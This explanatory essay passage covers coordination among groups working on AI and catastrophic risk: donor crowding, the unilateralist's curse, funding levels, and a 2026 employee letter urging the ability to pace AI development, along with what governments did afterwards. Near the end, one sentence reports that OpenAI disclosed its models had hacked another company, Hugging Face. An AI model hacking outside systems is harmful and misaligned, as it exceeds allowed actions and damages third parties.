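With ten donors, each holds back about 93 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody pays is 46 percent. With two donors, that chance would be 25 percent. Adding potential donors therefore makes the laboratory less likely to exist. Donors who care only about the common goal have no reason to hold back on purpose, but they may still assume that somebody else has already paid.

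One group's success can also damage another's plan. If a country followed Plan B in *AI 2040* and sabotaged China's AI programme, the treaty in Plan A would be much harder to negotiate. Such conflicts can occur even within one company. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with a call to slow AI development. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given large sums to a political group that sought to weaken state regulation of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*. By the end of November, both were jointly arguing for limits on superintelligence.

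### Dividing money and work

Crowding is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because it comes mostly from a lack of information. Organisations can publish what they would do with their next $100,000 and their next $1 million, and donors can publish what they have promised, so that later donors can see which gaps remain. Somebody has to check the figures, since an organisation that overstates its needs will attract more money. For example, a donor can ask an organisation what it cut the last time it missed its fundraising target. Donors also need to announce their plans before they pay, or they may all fill the same gap at once.

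Donors can agree on what share each will pay so that they don't wait for each other. A simple rule is to pay in proportion to their budgets. A donor who gives $30 million a year and one who gives $10 million would fill a $4 million gap with $3 million and $1 million. The rule is harder to apply when they disagree about a project. A donor who thinks it is worth little will want to pay a small share, while one who thinks it is excellent has a reason to hide that.

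A very large donor can make everyone else's gifts less effective than they seem. Suppose a research group needs $1 million and a foundation always pays whatever others don't. If someone gives the group $100,000, the foundation pays $900,000 instead of $1 million. The group still gets $1 million, and the person has in effect given $100,000 to whatever the foundation funds next. That is fine if the person trusts the foundation's judgement, but not if they gave because they disagreed with it.

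GiveWell discussed this problem in 2015 while advising Good Ventures, a foundation that gave large sums to the charities GiveWell recommended. One option was for the foundation to pay only a fair share of each charity's funding gap. The $100,000 would then reach the research group unless other donors had already filled the rest of the gap. But the group would be underfunded if too few other donors gave.

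Groups can divide work as well as money. A group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than another group would, even if the other group is better at everything. The table shows how much each of two imaginary groups could achieve in a year spent entirely on one task.

| | Units of progress on a treaty | Units of progress on research |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 8 |
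| Group B | 3 | 2 |

Group A is better at both tasks. But it gives up two units of research for every unit of progress it makes on the treaty, while Group B gives up only two thirds of a unit. If both groups split their time equally between the tasks, together they achieve 3.5 units on the treaty and 5 on research. If Group B works only on the treaty and Group A spends an eighth of its time on the treaty and the rest on research, they still achieve 3.5 units on the treaty, but 7 on research.

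Real groups can't measure their progress this precisely, but some differences between them are obvious. Only governments can sign treaties, and only AI companies can change how they train their models. Employees of those companies know things that outsiders don't, though they may risk more by speaking. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and they posted that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). An independent group may be better placed to publish criticism, even if it knows less.

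Groups that share information and plans may also share mistakes. Funders can guard against this by reserving money for people who reject a common assumption. Suppose the most popular approach has a 15 percent chance of success if a certain assumption is true and no chance if it is false, and the assumption is 80 percent likely to be true. The approach has a 12 percent chance overall. Moving a tenth of the money to a rival approach might reduce the 15 percent to 14.5, which lowers the overall chance to 11.6 percent. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of working when the assumption is false, it adds 1 percentage point, and the combined chance rises to 12.6 percent.

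A fund's voting rule affects whether unusual ideas get money. If ten reviewers score every proposal and the fund follows the average, a proposal that one reviewer loves and nine dislike will nearly always lose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the programmer Jaan Tallinn and other donors, designed its process to favour projects that at least one reviewer is excited about. This helps unusual ideas, but it also helps bad ideas that one reviewer has misjudged. That may be acceptable when a bad project can do no harm beyond wasting money.

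### The unilateralist's curse

One group's misjudgement may be enough for a bad project to cause serious harm. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a virus more infectious, and each is considering publishing the method to help vaccine research. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent.

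Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They showed that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good. In the example, every laboratory has a 90 percent chance of judging correctly. The EA Forum's entry on the curse gives other examples, including a country that decides alone to use geoengineering against climate change and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

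The variety that helps a portfolio also worsens the unilateralist's curse. If all ten laboratories relied on the same evidence and always reached the same judgement, the chance of publication would be only 10 percent. Independent thinkers are more likely to include someone who finds an approach that works, but also someone who makes a dangerous mistake.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay. Everyone else thought the item was worth less, which is evidence that the winner overestimated it. Similarly, a group that wants to act when others don't can treat their restraint as evidence that it has overestimated the value of acting.

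Suppose half of all proposals of a certain kind are harmful. Each group has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful proposal and, because the good ones are unfamiliar, only a 20 percent chance of approving a good one. A group that approves a proposal without knowing what others think should consider it 67 percent likely to be good. If it then learns that nine other groups examined the proposal and rejected it, the probability falls to 41 percent. If the other groups never examined the proposal, their silence isn't evidence against it, and the probability stays at 67 percent.

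Bostrom and colleagues argue for a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what others in their position think before acting alone. Groups can do this by discussing the decision, voting on it, or agreeing to defer to the others. The next table uses the same probabilities to show what happens if a project needs approval from several of the ten groups.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
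|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 percent | 89 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent | 62 percent |
| 3 | 7 percent | 32 percent |
| 6 | 0.01 percent | 0.6 percent |

A majority vote blocks nearly every harmful project, but also nearly every good one. The best rule depends on how the damage from a harmful project compares with the benefit of a good one. If they are equal, requiring two approvals gives the best result on average. If the damage is three times the benefit, three approvals are best. If the benefit is three times the damage, each group should be free to act alone.

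Groups that can't consult each other can still require stronger evidence before approving a project. If each group becomes strict enough to approve a harmful project only 1 percent of the time, the chance that somebody launches one falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent. But strict groups also reject more good projects. If their errors follow a bell curve, the chance that somebody launches a good one falls from 89 percent to about 26 percent. Requiring three approvals is better on both counts, so groups gain more from consulting each other than from each becoming stricter alone.

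The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues against deferring. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection, since many people who made important improvements acted against the views of most of their contemporaries. A rule of deference also gives people who benefit from the status quo an easy way to silence a whistleblower.

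History is a better guide to actions that people can reverse than to ones that could kill everyone. The case for deferring to other groups is therefore strong when a group wants to publish dangerous biological methods, which nobody can take back, and weak when it wants to fund an eccentric theorist. Frédéric Joliot's refusal to keep his nuclear measurements secret in 1939 was like publishing dangerous methods, because other laboratories couldn't undo it by keeping their own results secret.

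### How effort is divided today

Governments provide much of the money for reducing global catastrophic risks, but they usually budget for particular threats or agencies instead of existential risk as a whole. The American government's AI safety centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The British government announced another £500 million, only part of which concerns catastrophic risk. The money is for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

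Older threats have larger budgets. In the mid-2020s the American government was spending about $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, roughly $1 billion on an agency that develops drugs and vaccines against pandemics and biological attacks, and over $100 million on asteroid defence at NASA. International work against biological weapons receives far less. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the annual budget of the body that supports the treaty banning them at $1.4 million.

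Comparing these sums shows little about whether the money is divided sensibly, because the programmes also serve other purposes. Governments would pay for vaccines and nuclear security even if nobody had heard of existential risk. It would be more useful to compare how much an extra dollar would achieve in each field, but that can't be worked out from the budgets.

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety research and about 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. The technical researchers are spread across approaches such as studying what happens inside models, testing models for dangerous abilities, and limiting the damage that a misaligned model could do. By comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have about 26,000 staff combined, according to a July 2026 count that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open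 Letter*. The comparison is rough because McAleese's estimate is a year older and includes some people at those companies.

A few donors control much of the private money. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been one of the largest private funders of work to prevent AI and biological catastrophes. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The areas ranged from experiments on models that fake good behaviour to speculative new ideas for aligning superintelligence, so a single funder had planned a varied portfolio by itself.

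When a field depends on a few donors, losing one can change the whole field, even if the dangers it works on have not become smaller. The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear risks, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the field. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on catastrophic risks, before the cryptocurrency company behind it collapsed in November 2022.

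Large funders therefore plan their own portfolios, but the division of work between them looks mostly unplanned. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund plans across several risks, but its first round of grants was tiny compared with the sums above.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies together signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun people's ability to control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down by itself, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

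The letter asked for the ability to slow down, but not for an immediate slowdown. News reports sometimes blurred this distinction. For example, Gold (2026) wrote in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow development. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction was one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign without agreeing on how severe the danger was or when to act.

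The letter had 1,171 signers by 29 July, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Senior people at Google DeepMind signed too, but Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was missing. The table shows the early count he quotes, which takes staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Company's response |
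|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8 percent | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3 percent | Supported its aim and offered to help |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9 percent | Gave a general statement about safety |

Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, according to a statement Metz and Ghaffary quote in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment. About 4 percent of the three companies' staff had signed the letter when Mowshowitz quoted the count, so we can't tell from it what most employees think, but we can tell that many of the most senior researchers agree on the need to prepare.

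John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It could matter a great deal if each company is willing to slow down if its rivals do, because a company that wrongly believes its rivals want to race will race too.

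Common knowledge would matter less if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so knowing that they would all prefer a slower pace changes nothing unless someone can enforce an agreement. Amodei seems to agree that enforcement is necessary. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he wrote in a November essay that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

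Companies can sometimes slow down a little without a law. Anthropic delayed the next stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, after OpenAI had delayed some of its own work, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is still far shorter than the ten-year slowdown in *AI 2040*.

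Cooperation between companies can also serve their own interests. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, because large companies can afford to comply with new rules and small ones can't. His objection about cost is reasonable and supports limiting the rules to the most capable models, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

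### What governments did after the letter

In September, Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month, leaders of several AI companies signed a 308-word voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

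Some officials took a tougher approach under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and a new White House task force began considering how liability laws might apply to them. But these steps concern the companies' conduct and would not by themselves give governments a way to control the pace of AI development.

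The closest thing to the international effort the signers wanted was a series of talks between the United States and China. In September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

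In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The talks could still help with part of what the signers asked for, since Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would be useful in a treaty, but verifying compliance would take much more.

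Congress had passed no new AI safety law by the beginning of December. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would require large AI developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that voters seemed to want action on AI, but that it was unclear what Congress would do.

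On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He wants governments to agree that humans must keep control of AI, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must be kept from people who would misuse it. His announcement followed a letter from the AI Security Institute, which found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

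These decisions are hard to attribute to the employees' letter. OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, which gave governments and companies a strong reason to act even without the letter. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already called for an international body to set standards for advanced AI, and Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow down. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, five days before the letter came out. The British government's announcement mentions the AI Security Institute's advice and Burnham's talks with AI executives, but not the letter.

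The clearest direct effect is a set of policy proposals. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed the letter's claims and then worked with several colleagues on recommendations for the US government. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests measures such as developing verification technology faster and preparing for international cooperation. Fist, Khan and their colleagues aren't sure the benefits of pacing AI would outweigh the disadvantages, so they chose measures that would cost little or be useful even if nobody needed to slow down.

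The letter may also have made it safer for executives to support a slower pace in public, since they could see that rivals' senior staff agreed. Amodei's September essay and Altman's quick agreement with it are consistent with that. But both men had supported the idea by the time the letter appeared or soon afterwards, and the hacking incident could explain their later statements equally well. Someone estimating the value of a similar letter should count the proposals this one prompted and perhaps a small increase in the chance of an agreement, but not the American accord or the British plan.
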